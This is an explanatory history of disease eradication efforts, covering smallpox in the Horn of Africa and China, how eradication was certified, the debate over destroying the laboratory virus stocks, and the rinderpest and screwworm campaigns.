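In Ethiopia, the first obstacle was the malaria eradication programme, which had 8,000 workers and more than $8 million a year but was making little progress. Its American adviser and his Ethiopian counterpart persuaded the health minister that a smallpox programme would ruin it. For nearly three years the government refused even to let WHO staff visit, according to *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen*, the official history's chapter on the region.

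In October 1969 a junior Ethiopian official agreed to a visit while the minister was abroad. Henderson and a colleague flew in at once and drafted a plan, which the minister received coldly. But Kurt Weithaler, an Austrian who ran the Imperial Guard's hospital, showed it to Emperor Haile Selassie, who ordered the minister to support it. Fieldwork began in January 1971 with 39 people. The malaria programme refused to lend its spare vehicles and moved them to a remote desert area.

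Ethiopia's programme existed because the emperor had ordered it, but it continued after the army deposed him in 1974, in the middle of a famine and several armed revolts. Weithaler ran it as WHO's senior adviser, and WHO paid for transport, supplies and field expenses. The Ethiopian government mainly paid the salaries of health officers who stayed in their jobs. The new government was a better partner than the old one. In 1975 it declared smallpox eradication a top priority and let students from its literacy campaign help with searches. The farmers' associations it later set up also helped, because searchers could ask their leaders about cases.

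Smallpox workers had to negotiate access to rebel areas locally. In Eritrea, where separatists were fighting the government, the programme's only officer was Tadesse Fissehaye, an Eritrean. He contacted the armed groups, explained the work and usually got permission to travel. He contained 65 outbreaks in 1971 and ten in 1972, and local transmission ended that December. The early start mattered because the fighting later became much worse.

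Elsewhere, armed groups kidnapped staff and killed at least three. A grenade destroyed one helicopter. The American and Austrian embassies withdrew their volunteers in 1975, although the Japanese volunteers stayed. For long periods, teams could not enter the Blue Nile gorge. A schoolboy with relatives in a hostile village there went to visit and brought back scabs from a child who had been ill. A laboratory confirmed smallpox, but that was not enough to stop the outbreak. When fighting eased in another part of the gorge in January 1976, teams found that the virus had been spreading there undetected.

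Annual cases still fell from 26,329 in 1971 to 4,439 in 1974, with a staff of fewer than 100 for most of that time. The last known patient fell ill on 9 August 1976.

### Somalia, 1976–1977

Somalia had a functioning government and more health workers per person than Ethiopia. It also had a strong reason to hide smallpox. Its officials had criticised Ethiopia's programme for years, and the two countries were close to war over the Ogaden, a desert region of Ethiopia where many Somali nomads lived.

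*Somalia and Djibouti*, the official history's account of this last episode, describes how Somali staff tried to contain outbreaks in secret during 1976. WHO's smallpox adviser in the country knew about the outbreaks. In September the disease reached Mogadishu, the capital, just as WHO was preparing to announce the world's last case. By then Somali border police had detained Bert van Ramshorst, a WHO adviser working in Ethiopia. He told Somali officials about the work there, which made it harder for them to believe that any outbreak could be blamed on Ethiopia. On 14 September they decided to send specimens from two patients to WHO for testing.

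The Somali government still did not tell the whole truth. The first five patients claimed to have come from Ethiopia, where 150 workers then spent six months searching for outbreaks that didn't exist. The Mogadishu hospital officially recorded 34 smallpox patients in 1976, but its unofficial register, which WHO saw only in 1978, listed more than 500. Iran and Iraq had also suppressed reports in the early 1970s, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*.

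WHO staff asked to search the rest of Somalia, but the health minister first demanded at least $2 million. The staff thought this was far too much and offered $350,000. The search finally began in March 1977 and uncovered an epidemic across the south. WHO ended up spending $2.2 million there that year.

Once the government decided to cooperate, it did so fully, declaring an emergency in May. In June, aircraft from Canada, Sweden and Britain delivered vehicles because commercial airlines had stopped shipments for fear of war. More than 3,000 Somali workers were soon in the field. Nomads had very little immunity, and the virus could survive for months in a band of fewer than 100 people, so teams vaccinated widely as well as around outbreaks. They recorded 3,229 cases in 1977. The last patient was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook whose rash appeared on 26 October.

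In July the Somali army occupied most of the Ogaden and shut out health staff, and for almost two months nobody searched there for smallpox. WHO advisers then set up five posts on the Somali side of the border and hired people who had worked for the Ethiopian programme. These searchers knew the area and already had maps, so the campaign could still use their knowledge after losing its access and its Ethiopian partner. They brought back 151 specimens, and none contained smallpox.

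### Deferral, refusal and war

Western and central Africa became free of smallpox in 1970; Brazil, Zaire and South Africa in 1971; Indonesia and Sudan in 1972; and Pakistan in 1974. India, Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Somalia followed between 1975 and 1977. WHO had wanted to start in Ethiopia and Yemen in 1967 rather than leave the hardest countries until last, but others made the decisions that caused most of the delays.

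| Place | What was late | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen | Plan signed in 1961, full campaign from 1969 | Civil war and a coup |
| Ethiopia | Start of the programme, 1967 to 1971 | Government refusal |
| Ethiopia | Extra money and staff, 1973 to late 1975 | Deliberate deferral |
| Ogaden desert | Serious effort, until March 1976 | Wrong forecast |
| Somalia | National search, 1976 to March 1977 | Concealment and refusal |

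Yemen began its vaccination campaign late, but by luck the delay did little harm. An epidemic between 1957 and 1963 had left many people immune, and the last known cases occurred just before the campaign began. The campaign soon collapsed, but it was not needed to end smallpox there.

The clearest deferral was WHO's decision to concentrate on Asia and run only a small programme in Ethiopia. It had too little money for both, and variola major in Asia was far deadlier than the mild form in Ethiopia. The deferral had a natural end point, and resources moved to Ethiopia once Asia was nearly clear. The malaria campaign had made no comparable arrangement for tropical Africa. Ethiopia also had enough staff to reduce its cases during the delay. The delay still harmed its neighbours, because travellers from Ethiopia caused outbreaks in Kenya, Somalia and what is now Djibouti.

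Planners mistakenly sent their best staff to the highlands rather than the Ogaden desert, because they expected smallpox to die out among the desert's scattered nomads, as it had in other thinly populated places. Their surveillance in the desert was poor, so they had little evidence that this was happening.

### Running out of money in 1976

The intensified programme had used about $98 million in international assistance by 1979, twice the original forecast. Donors did not become much more generous as eradication neared. In its proposed budget for 1976–77, WHO cut its own smallpox allocation by 29 per cent while asking others for special donations.

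On 17 February 1976, when the only known smallpox was in Ethiopia, Henderson wrote to WHO's regional director for the Eastern Mediterranean that "we simply don't have the money" to continue there beyond April or May. Funds for Bangladesh, where searches had to go on, would run out in March. In the same memo, he worried about undiscovered smallpox in Sudan and Somalia and wanted to send an epidemiologist to work with both programmes, but was concerned about the cost.

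WHO staff had estimated in July 1975 that they would need $1.56 million in 1976 on top of the regular budget, and they had $345,000. In May 1976 the United States contributed $3 million, which paid for more local workers in Ethiopia. The country still had 43 active outbreaks at the end of that month. Without new money, the programme would probably have had to cut back about ten weeks before Ethiopia's last known case, although the memo was partly an appeal and WHO might have found emergency funds.

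### Would HIV have stopped the campaign?

A common argument is that the campaign would have failed if it had lasted into the HIV epidemic. Smallpox vaccine contains live vaccinia virus, which can spread through the body of someone with a badly weakened immune system. This happened in 1984 to an American army recruit with undiagnosed HIV. Mass vaccination where HIV was common could have caused serious illness and turned people against the programme.

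HIV would have made smallpox eradication slower and more dangerous, but the claim that it would have made eradication impossible goes too far. Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, four years after the last natural smallpox case, and HIV became common in the Horn of Africa only later. The campaign would have had to run perhaps ten years later to meet a large epidemic there. Containment would also have exposed fewer people to the vaccine than mass vaccination. Around Rahima Banu's house, teams set out to vaccinate 18,150 people. If 5 per cent of them had been living with HIV, about 900 would have been at some risk, and only those with advanced disease at high risk. Most health officials would probably have gone ahead against variola major. The decision would have been harder for variola minor, which killed about one patient in fifty. German doctors had already given a weakened vaccine called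 MVA to more than 100,000 people in the 1970s, although nobody had tested it against smallpox itself.

Even without HIV, a much shorter delay could have done serious damage. The last outbreak in the Ethiopian Ogaden ended in August 1976, and the Somali army closed the area to health staff eleven months later. If the money had run out in the spring of 1976 and work had stopped for a year, the virus could still have been circulating among nomads in the middle of a war, as tens of thousands of refugees left for Somalia and Djibouti.

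## Proving smallpox was gone, and putting off the destruction of the virus

When Ali Maow Maalin fell ill in October 1977, nobody knew that he was the last patient in the chain of infection. Governments could safely stop vaccinating only if they believed the chain had ended. But Iran, Iraq and Somalia had all recently hidden outbreaks, so a health ministry's report of zero cases was weak evidence. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of WHO's official history, describes how the smallpox unit in Geneva tried to make such reports believable.

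International commissions could examine only a tiny part of a country's population, a problem WHO had already met when it certified countries as free of malaria. They therefore tested the country's surveillance to judge whether health workers would have found smallpox if it had still been there.

### Two years without a case

The basic rule for declaring a country free of smallpox was that it had to go at least two years without a case while under active surveillance. A scientific group chose this period in 1967 without much discussion, but later experience supported it. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, staff found outbreaks after they thought transmission had ended, but never more than 34 weeks after.

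Waiting helps because a longer chain of infection is more likely to be detected. If each smallpox patient infects the next after two or three weeks, an unseen chain needs at least 35 cases to last two years. According to *A Chronology of Progress, 1967-1980*, field staff in 1967 thought that health services were reporting only about one case in 100. If each case has a 1 per cent chance of being detected, a chain of 40 cases will go undetected 67 per cent of the time. If each case has a 10 per cent chance, that falls to 1.5 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, a chain of 500 cases would go undetected less than 1 per cent of the time, so a long wait can make up for weak surveillance.

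The real odds of detection were worse, because cases in one chain tend to occur in the same remote district or under the same secretive government. But the principle helped in western Africa, where surveillance had declined after 1972. The commission arrived in 1976, six years after the region's last case. In that time, local health services had noticed outbreaks of other rare diseases, such as Lassa fever, within a year of their start.

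### Searches, rewards and scars

Search teams concentrated on border areas, districts with few clinics and the villages where the last known outbreaks had occurred. They usually tried to reach communities with 20–25 per cent of a country's population. In the last infected countries, including India, Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Somalia, they searched the whole country house to house several times. Other staff then revisited a random sample of places to check that the searchers had been there.

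Cash rewards for reporting smallpox began in Indonesia, where local officials had hidden cases because they feared punishment. In parts of India, superiors transferred health officers who reported cases, because they took each case as a sign of poor vaccination work. The reward gave junior staff a reason to bypass their officers. The amounts rose as cases became rarer, and in 1978 WHO offered $1,000 to the first person anywhere to report a confirmed case spread from person to person. Many reports followed, some from France and the United States, but all were false alarms.

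Supervisors also used the reward to check the searchers' work. They asked villagers whether they had heard of it and how much it was worth. Because the amount kept changing, the answers showed roughly how recently someone had told them about it. In Somalia in late 1978, 79 per cent of settled households and 78 per cent of nomadic ones knew about the reward.

Survey teams used facial scars to find out when smallpox had last been present in an area. About 70 per cent of people who survived Asian variola major had permanent pockmarks on their faces, so the teams examined children and asked when those with pockmarks had been ill. In western Africa they included children up to the age of 15, some of whom were old enough to have had smallpox. If a team found no scars at all, its supervisors had reason to doubt its work. National teams carried out these surveys in 34 African and five Asian countries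 and found no child whose illness was more recent than the last reported case.

This method didn't work for variola minor. In Somalia, only 7 per cent of patients had five or more facial scars a year after recovery. Searchers there looked for chickenpox instead, since health workers sometimes confused the two diseases and a system that found most chickenpox would probably find smallpox too. They sent samples from suspicious rashes to the laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow. The laboratories tested 288 specimens in 1974 and 8,930 in 1978 and 1979 together. None of those 8,930, about three-quarters of which came from Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia, contained smallpox virus.

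### The international commissions

The first commission, for South America in 1973, did a poor job. The Brazilian government insisted on a Brazilian health official as chairman, and several members had worked on the eradication programme. They examined the records superficially and recommended continuing routine vaccination across the continent. Smallpox was gone from South America, but their work would not have convinced a sceptic.

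In 1974, WHO changed its approach for Indonesia and asked Australia and Malaysia to nominate members of the commission that would check whether smallpox was gone, because smallpox from Indonesia would threaten those countries first. Both nominees arrived with strong doubts that it was gone. One had heard rumours of cases in northern Sumatra, and the other thought smallpox was almost certainly spreading in the slums of Jakarta. Julie Sulianti Saroso, a senior Indonesian health official, invited the commission to "go anywhere, with anyone, and make any inquiries". The smallpox unit welcomed the doubters because their agreement would be more convincing.

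In all, 76 experts from 48 countries served on the commissions. They typically spent two or three days studying a country's own report and one to three weeks in the field, where they chose which villages and clinics to visit. They could declare themselves satisfied or list the measures that would satisfy them.

In late 1977 and 1978, WHO's advisers sorted the world's countries by how much evidence each should provide:

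| Countries | Evidence required | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox endemic in 1967 or later | Visit by an international commission | India, Ethiopia, Somalia |
| Free by 1967, but with poor surveillance, infected neighbours or too little known | Visit by selected experts | China, Iran, Thailand |
| Lower risk, but little detailed information | Detailed country report | Madagascar, Vietnam, Gulf states |
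| All others | Signed statement of two years without a case | Iceland, Soviet Union |

Special measures applied to 79 countries, and international commissions certified 63 of them. A Global Commission of scientists and health officials, set up in 1978, judged the evidence as a whole.

The commissions that certified eradication were not fully independent of the campaign. Henderson, who had run the campaign until early 1977, sat on both the Global Commission and the final commission for Ethiopia. The smallpox unit decided when countries were ready for a visit and drafted the Global Commission's final report. However, the Global Commission did sometimes withhold approval. In December 1978 it deferred a decision on China, Iraq, South Africa and two other countries because the evidence was insufficient.

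### The Horn of Africa

War continued in the Horn of Africa during the two-year wait. Nomads and refugees moved constantly between Ethiopia, Somalia, Kenya and Djibouti, so four commissions visited these countries at the same time in October 1979.

Somalia was easier to search because its government controlled the whole country. *The Completion of Global Certification*, another chapter of the official history, counts nine national searches in 1978 and 1979, although the earliest missed some districts. Staff investigated more than 31,000 cases of fever with rash, and none was smallpox.

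In Ethiopia, workers relied on farmers' associations, local cooperatives of about 500–1,000 people. Between November 1978 and April 1979, the workers visited 20,322 of the 20,828 associations and reached about two-thirds of the population directly or through neighbours. They also returned to the sites of the last outbreaks in 64 of the 99 districts that had reported smallpox since 1971. They found two outbreaks that earlier teams had missed, but both had occurred before Ethiopia's last known case. War and resettlement kept them out of the other 35 districts, mainly in Eritrea and the Ogaden.

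The cross-border searches into the Ogaden, run from Somalia in 1977–78, partly filled this gap. The rebels let a WHO epidemiologist, Mohamed El Naggar, work inside the area. His 20 searchers visited 33,000 houses, and independent assessors found that they had reached about 95 per cent of their assigned houses. But some searchers elsewhere in the Ogaden had probably exaggerated rumours of smallpox, because such reports kept them in work.

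The remaining uncertainty concerned four of the 151 specimens from the Ogaden, which seemed to contain poxvirus particles. Two were contaminated with vaccine, and an epidemiologist ruled out smallpox in the third patient. Nobody could trace the fourth patient, who came from the district where Ethiopia's last known case had occurred. Searchers worked there from August 1977 to March 1978 and found no smallpox.

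People also left areas that searchers could not enter. Djibouti searched its whole territory twice after 10,000–20,000 refugees arrived from the Ogaden, and Saudi Arabia checked pilgrims from the region. Neither found smallpox. The commissions certified all four countries, and WHO announced the result on 26 October 1979, exactly two years after Maalin's rash appeared.

### China

WHO had little information about smallpox in China. It had no official contact with the People's Republic until 1972, and in 1973 a Chinese delegate said only that vaccination had in practice ended smallpox by 1959. Chinese officials saw no reason to prove it. In 1978 they declined a seat on the Global Commission and a visit from its members.

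The smallpox unit looked for evidence outside China. It asked travellers to watch for pockmarked children and received about 15 reports, all describing pockmarks only in adults. In Nepal in 1975, surveyors examined 2,350 Tibetan refugees and found 43 with pockmarks. None was younger than 14, and none remembered catching smallpox after 1961.

WHO staff and intermediaries spent more than a year persuading Chinese officials that WHO didn't doubt their word but needed documents to convince other countries. In July 1979 Frank Fenner, the Australian virologist who chaired the Global Commission, and Joel Breman of the smallpox unit visited Beijing, Shanghai and Yunnan, a southern province with some of the last known cases. They found detailed local records going back more than 20 years. They could not get to Tibet, so Chinese staff surveyed 15,661 people there in August. All 125 people with pockmarks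 were at least 20 years old. The Global Commission certified China on 9 December 1979.

The Chinese account was incomplete, however. In 1984 WHO learned of outbreaks in Inner Mongolia and Shanxi between 1962 and 1965, with 318 cases. Variolators, traditional practitioners who gave people live smallpox virus to make them immune, had caused the outbreaks. Some had kept the virus in sealed jars with honey and inoculated their own children with it every year. The pockmark surveys had covered neither region. The Global Commission was right that China was free of smallpox in 1979, but had the wrong date for the country's last case. The error did no harm because the outbreaks had ended at least 14 years earlier.

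On 8 May 1980 the World Health Assembly unanimously accepted that smallpox had been eradicated and that there was no evidence it would return as an endemic disease.

### Virus in laboratories

The definition of eradication covered only illness in people. Some experts wanted it to include the destruction of all remaining smallpox virus, but the official history calls this "impracticable and unenforceable", since nobody could search every laboratory freezer in the world.

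WHO asked laboratories to give up their virus voluntarily. It had identified at least 76 that held some, and by July 1978 only 14 of those still did. The next month Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England who worked above a laboratory experimenting with the virus, caught smallpox. She died in September. Her mother caught the disease from her and survived. Investigators have never agreed on how the virus reached Parker. Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, had been on the commissions that certified Afghanistan and Pakistan free of smallpox. The Global Commission treated the outbreak like a contained imported case, so the two-year wait did not start again.

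By the mid-1980s all known stocks of the smallpox virus were in two places, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. The American stock is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. In 1994 Russia moved the former Soviet stock from Moscow to Vector, a research centre at Koltsovo in Siberia.

### The Soviet weapons programme

In 1967 alone, the Soviet Union gave more than 75 million doses of vaccine to other countries. It was also developing smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). According to him, the military ordered a stockpile of about 20 tonnes of smallpox in the 1970s, and scientists at Vector later worked on the weapon. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the country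 had run an illegal biological weapons programme, but much of the detail about smallpox comes from former insiders such as Alibek.

There had also been an outbreak that the Soviet government did not report to WHO. In 1971 ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port in Soviet Kazakhstan, and three died. Thirty years later Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister, told a Moscow newspaper that the outbreak had followed a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea. Others think the virus may have reached Aralsk naturally. Burgasov had served on the Global Commission and signed its declaration of eradication.

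The declaration was still correct, because the commissions had verified that people were no longer catching smallpox from one another. The disease caused visible rashes and often left scars, and neighbours remembered both, so outsiders could learn a good deal even when a government was unhelpful. A hidden weapons laboratory is much harder to find, because virus in a freezer infects nobody and the few people who know about it may go to prison for talking. Verifying hidden activity, whether in biology or in AI, requires access to places and people that a government wants to conceal.

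The commissions had no such access. The Soviet Union only had to sign a statement that it had been free of smallpox for two years, which could be true even while it was making smallpox weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention banned such work from 1975, but had no inspection system. Yet if the Global Commission had insisted on proof that no state had secret stocks, it could never have certified eradication, and countries might have kept vaccinating for decades.

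### Why the virus still exists

WHO's advisers first proposed the end of 1993 as the date for destroying the two known stocks of smallpox virus. The World Health Assembly later chose 30 June 1999. In May 1999, according to WHO's secretariat, the Assembly instead let both laboratories keep the virus for research until 2002 at the latest. In 2002 it extended this permission without setting a new deadline.

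In 2011 the Assembly reaffirmed its earlier decisions but put off discussing a date for destroying the virus until 2014. Third World Network, an advocacy group that reported critically on the delay, cites sources who said that the United States had lobbied other governments, up to heads of state. In 2014 the Assembly again set no date. In the 1970s WHO had put off extra work in Ethiopia until Asia was nearly clear of smallpox. The delay in destroying the virus had no comparable end point, because researchers could always propose another study.

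Supporters of destruction argue that the known stocks could be released by accident or stolen, and that the most important research is finished. "Let's destroy the virus and be done with it," Henderson told The Independent in 2014. By then, an independent advisory group had concluded that the research no longer had a compelling public health purpose. WHO's main advisory committee was more divided. By 2019, according to a summary by the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, the committee saw no need for live virus in vaccine work beyond studies already approved. Its members disagreed about whether work on diagnostic tests needed live virus, but the committee thought that developers of antiviral drugs still did.

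Russia and the United States have been the strongest opponents of destroying the virus. In 2014 Russia pointed to its work on antiviral drugs, and the United States argued that someone might make the virus from synthetic DNA. Think Global Health adds that undergraduates can now study the synthesis of viral genomes, once a subject for Nobel laureates, so an outbreak might begin far from the two laboratories that hold the virus. That risk is a good reason to develop drugs and vaccines, but a weaker reason to keep the original stocks, because a government that needed live virus later might be able to make it too.

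Scientists had published a complete sequence of the smallpox virus by 1994, so destroying the stocks in 1996 would have come too late to prevent the risk of synthesis. The People's Health Movement argues that it would have prevented that risk, on the mistaken premise that nobody had yet sequenced the virus.

Forgotten stocks are another concern. Worthy News reported that government employees found old vials labelled "variola" in a storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, in July 2014. Two of them later tested positive for live virus. Neither destroying nor keeping the two official stocks would have removed those vials.

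In 2024 the World Health Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for research. The next review is due by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. Independent experts inspect the two laboratories that hold the virus. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists eight inspections in Atlanta and seven at Koltsovo since 2009. There were no visits to Koltsovo between February 2019 and October 2023, but they resumed while Russia was at war in Ukraine.

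The arrangement has also survived one of the two host governments leaving WHO. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced on 22 January that the United States had left, after ending its funding and withdrawing its staff. WHO inspectors still visited the Atlanta laboratory from 27 April to 1 May. WHO (2026) reports that they found nothing needing immediate correction but asked for a plan to deal with smaller problems. They were there to check the safety and security of the declared stock, and had no mandate to look for the virus elsewhere.

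## Rinderpest and screwworm: stopping early and guarding a border

Two campaigns against animal diseases show what can happen once a disease seems to be gone. Rinderpest, or cattle plague, was a viral disease related to measles that could kill 95 per cent or more of infected animals. It almost disappeared from Africa in the 1970s, spread across the continent again in the 1980s, and ended only after a second campaign. The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle and other warm-blooded animals. The United States and its neighbours drove it out of North and Central America, then maintained a barrier in Panama that failed after about 16 years.

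### Joint Programme 15

Rinderpest was a good target for eradication because one vaccine worked against every strain, and animals that recovered were immune for life and no longer carried the virus (Roeder and Rich, *The Global Effort to Eradicate Rinderpest*, 2009). In 1961 the heads of Africa's veterinary services agreed on a joint campaign, known as Joint Programme 15. It began the next year around Lake Chad, in an area that spanned four countries and held about 8 million cattle. Teams tried to vaccinate every animal there every year for three years.

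| Country | Outbreaks a year, previous decade | 1962–63 | 1963–64 | 1964–65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 148 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Niger | 196 | 47 | 18 | 4 |
| Nigeria | 375 | 91 | 2 | 2 |
| Chad | 250 | 37 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 969 | 175 | 28 | 10 |

By 1976 the programme had worked in 22 countries, with money from African governments, Europe, the United States and Canada. An African agency now called the Inter-African Bureau for Animal Resources (IBAR) coordinated it. Many people thought the job was done. Jan Mulder, a livestock expert in Kenya at the time, recalls in the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) *EMPRES Transboundary Animal Diseases Bulletin* (2011) that special postage stamps celebrated the achievement.

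But the virus was still circulating in herds that moved between Mauritania and Mali, and in parts of eastern Africa.

### Why rinderpest came back

Once the international rounds ended, each government had to keep its own cattle immune. The vaccine protected an animal for life, but calves were born without lasting protection. Suppose 90 per cent of a herd is immune and unvaccinated calves replace a fifth of it each year. The immune share falls to 72 per cent after one year and 58 per cent after two. Veterinarians usually aimed for 80 to 90 per cent, although Roeder and Rich note that little research supported this target. In Niger, even the programme's own rounds were two years apart.

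The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) blames the return of rinderpest on the interruption of vaccination. Roeder and Rich put more weight on poor surveillance. Nigeria had no rinderpest after 1976 and kept vaccinating every year, but the disease still returned. People near the Mali–Mauritania border knew that the virus had survived there, yet no official body acknowledged it. Joint Programme 15 had no mandate to monitor countries after it finished, and WOAH, then known as OIE, depended on voluntary reports.

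Both explanations are probably right, since falling immunity let the virus spread and surveillance was too weak to detect it. But more vaccine alone would have been a poor remedy. Nigeria was already paying for vaccination, but too few animals stayed immune and nobody was checking how many did. The malaria programme in Sri Lanka had a similar weakness after 1964, when officials failed to act on a slow rise in cases.

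Nigeria's growing wealth made the epidemic worse, because its demand for beef drew cattle from as far away as Mauritania, Sudan and Ethiopia, and the virus came with them. By the time governments recognised the epidemic, it was well established. Many Fulani herders who lost their animals killed themselves. National emergency campaigns, many with FAO's help, brought the epidemic under control by 1986.

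### The second campaign

In the early 1980s IBAR asked the European Commission to pay for another Joint Programme 15. Mulder, by then a Commission official, describes months of argument. Some of his colleagues wanted to send vehicles and vaccine without conditions. Others pointed out that African governments employed plenty of veterinarians but gave them no operating money, so another short campaign would leave the same gap. The second group won, although countries in immediate danger still received emergency aid.

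The Pan-African Rinderpest Campaign ran from 1986 to 1998, with about €115 million from Europe. Alongside vaccination, it tried to make veterinary services more financially secure, for example by charging farmers or licensing private vets, with mixed results. *Rinderpest eradication and the resilience of African pastoralism* argues that such time-limited campaigns did not always leave behind good routine services for other diseases.

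Ethiopia made the most important change of method. Vaccinating the whole country would have taken at least 30 million doses a year, and teams had never given even a third of that. From 1993, two years after rebels overthrew the military government, veterinarians concentrated on the few areas where the virus persisted between epidemics. They also vaccinated narrow buffer zones and prepared to respond quickly if the virus escaped. This took fewer than 3 million doses a year, and the last reported outbreaks were in 1995. Roeder and Rich say that the plan was accepted only "after a major struggle", because officials were attached to mass vaccination.

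The virus persisted in remote, hot and often dangerous places, and the standard vaccine spoiled without refrigeration. In the 1980s Jeffrey Mariner, with American funding, changed how the vaccine was dried and stabilised. The new version lasted about a month in tropical heat, so vaccinators could carry it on foot for weeks.

### Working through wars in Sudan, Somalia and the Gulf

In southern Sudan, rinderpest control became part of Operation Lifeline Sudan, a UN relief operation during the civil war. UNICEF first coordinated the livestock work, and FAO later took over. Charities trained local people as animal health workers who could vaccinate cattle, treat common illnesses and report outbreaks. Treating other diseases mattered because herders worried less about rinderpest as it became rarer. By the end of 2002 one Swiss charity supported 206 such workers, with 30 supervisors and five veterinarians.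 Two of those veterinarians later became the region's chief veterinary officer and deputy.

The last confirmed rinderpest outbreak in southern Sudan was in 1998, seven years before the peace agreement. The project there coordinated closely with a matching government project in the north, even though the two sides were at war.

Somalia had no working central government for most of the campaign. An Italian charity, Terra Nuova, trained Somali veterinarians and signed agreements with local authorities, and later with a national veterinary authority. These agreements were needed partly because it was unclear who could speak for Somalia abroad or decide how to use the results. The work was also dangerous, and in January 1999 Manmohan Bogal was killed while supervising vaccination in the Gedo region.

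A separate campaign in West Asia had its coordination unit and main laboratory in Baghdad when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. FAO ran the unit from Rome in 1991 and from Amman after that. Iraq vaccinated 45 per cent of its cattle and buffaloes in 1991 and Kuwait none, but both reported full coverage in 1992. The vaccination figures are rough, as Egypt reported vaccinating 114 per cent of its animals. All 11 countries stayed in the campaign, including some that had been on opposite sides of the war. It may have helped that they paid most of the operating costs themselves, with only about $1.75 million from the UN. Rinderpest returned to Yemen, Oman and the United Arab Emirates after the project ended, and they did not control it until 1995.

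### Stopping vaccination in steps

The available blood tests could not distinguish a vaccinated animal from one that had been infected. Partial vaccination could also hide outbreaks by making them milder or smaller. A country therefore had to stop vaccinating before it could prove that the virus was gone, and many veterinary officials thought this was too risky.

A WOAH expert meeting in 1989 led to a procedure that let countries take the risk in stages:

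1. **Provisional freedom:** the country stopped vaccinating, declared that it had no known rinderpest and kept searching for cases.
2. **Freedom from disease:** after further surveillance without a case, it applied to WOAH for recognition.
3. **Freedom from infection:** blood surveys of randomly chosen herds had to show that the virus was not spreading unseen.

Experts reviewed each application, and WOAH's member countries then voted on it. In southern Sudan, vaccination ended in June 2002 and staff removed all remaining vaccine. They offered $500 to anyone who reported a confirmed outbreak, but nobody could claim it. Two annual surveys each tested more than 8,000 animals, and each found antibodies in four. Investigators followed up all eight cases and found no sign of infection. Sudan gained full recognition in 2008.

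Recognition could also bring trade. When Pakistan declared provisional freedom from rinderpest, importers lifted a ban and its cattle exports to the Middle East rose sharply. A country could therefore gain from finishing before its neighbours did, which made rinderpest less of a weakest-link problem than smallpox. Ethiopia also began exporting cattle and beef to Egypt, but foot-and-mouth disease soon stopped that trade.

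The last confirmed rinderpest outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and vaccine was last used in 2006. Specialists still argued about whether a mild strain was circulating where Kenya, Ethiopia and Somalia meet. A joint unit for the three countries spent several more years on searches and blood tests there. WOAH recognised Somalia as free of the disease in 2010, and by early 2011 it had reviewed all 198 countries and territories with susceptible animals.

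A committee of seven experts then examined the evidence as a whole, and FAO and WOAH declared rinderpest eradicated in 2011. The committee was not fully independent. Its chair, William Taylor, had worked on rinderpest control for decades, and another member, Daouda Sylla, had helped run the centre that tested Africa's vaccines. But no outbreak has been reported since the declaration.

### Rinderpest virus in laboratories

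After the declaration, a survey of 150 countries found rinderpest virus in 44 laboratories across 35 countries (Fournié, Beauvais and colleagues, *Rinderpest Virus Sequestration and Use in Posteradication Era*, 2013). Some of these laboratories still used it to make vaccine or do experiments. By 2022, only 14 known institutions held any (Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues, *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication*, 2022).

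FAO and WOAH encouraged laboratories to sequence their rinderpest samples and then destroy them. The 2011 committee had argued that full sequences would reduce the need to keep live virus, and it wanted a ban on recreating the virus from its sequence without approval. Reducing these stocks has been easier than destroying the last smallpox virus, probably because rinderpest does not infect people and governments have less reason to keep it for defence research.

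### How sterile flies eliminate a wild population

Screwworm control works because a female fly normally mates only once. Workers breed flies in a factory, sterilise them with radiation and release them from aircraft. A wild female that mates with a sterile male lays eggs that do not hatch.

Suppose an area has 1 million wild females and 1 million wild males, and each female with a fertile mate leaves five daughters and five sons. The programme releases 9 million sterile males each generation, and these compete equally with the wild males.

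| Generation | Wild females | Share with a fertile mate | Females that reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 5.3% | 26,300 |
| 3 | 131,600 | 1.4% | 1,900 |
| 4 | 9,500 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | almost none | 0 |

An insecticide that killed 90 per cent of flies in each generation would also halve the population at first, but the rate of decline would stay the same, so 62,500 females would remain in the fifth generation instead of 50. Sterile males become more effective as wild flies become rarer, whereas in most campaigns each remaining case takes more effort.

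Sterile releases can fail if a programme responds too late. In this example, 9 million sterile males can shrink a population of up to 2.25 million wild males. Above that number, the wild population grows despite the releases, so a factory that easily deals with stray flies may be too small for a large outbreak.

### From the United States to Panama

The United States considered the screwworm eradicated at home in 1966 (Gibbs, 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*). But flies kept crossing its border with Mexico, which is more than 3,000 kilometres long, and in 1972 the United States had about 95,000 cases. That year the two governments set up a joint commission to push the fly south. Its factory in Chiapas, in southern Mexico, could eventually produce about 500 million sterile flies a week. Mexico was free of the screwworm by 1991, and most of Central America followed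 over the next decade.

Panama completed the advance in 2006. Its border with Colombia is about a tenth as long as the US-Mexico border, so it was a much cheaper place to stop. A joint commission of Panama and the United States ran a new factory, inspected animals and dropped about 15 million sterile flies a week over the Darién, the forested region next to Colombia. The barrier cost roughly $15 million a year, and the United States paid most of it. The Chiapas factory closed a few years later, leaving Panama's as the region's only large source of sterile flies.

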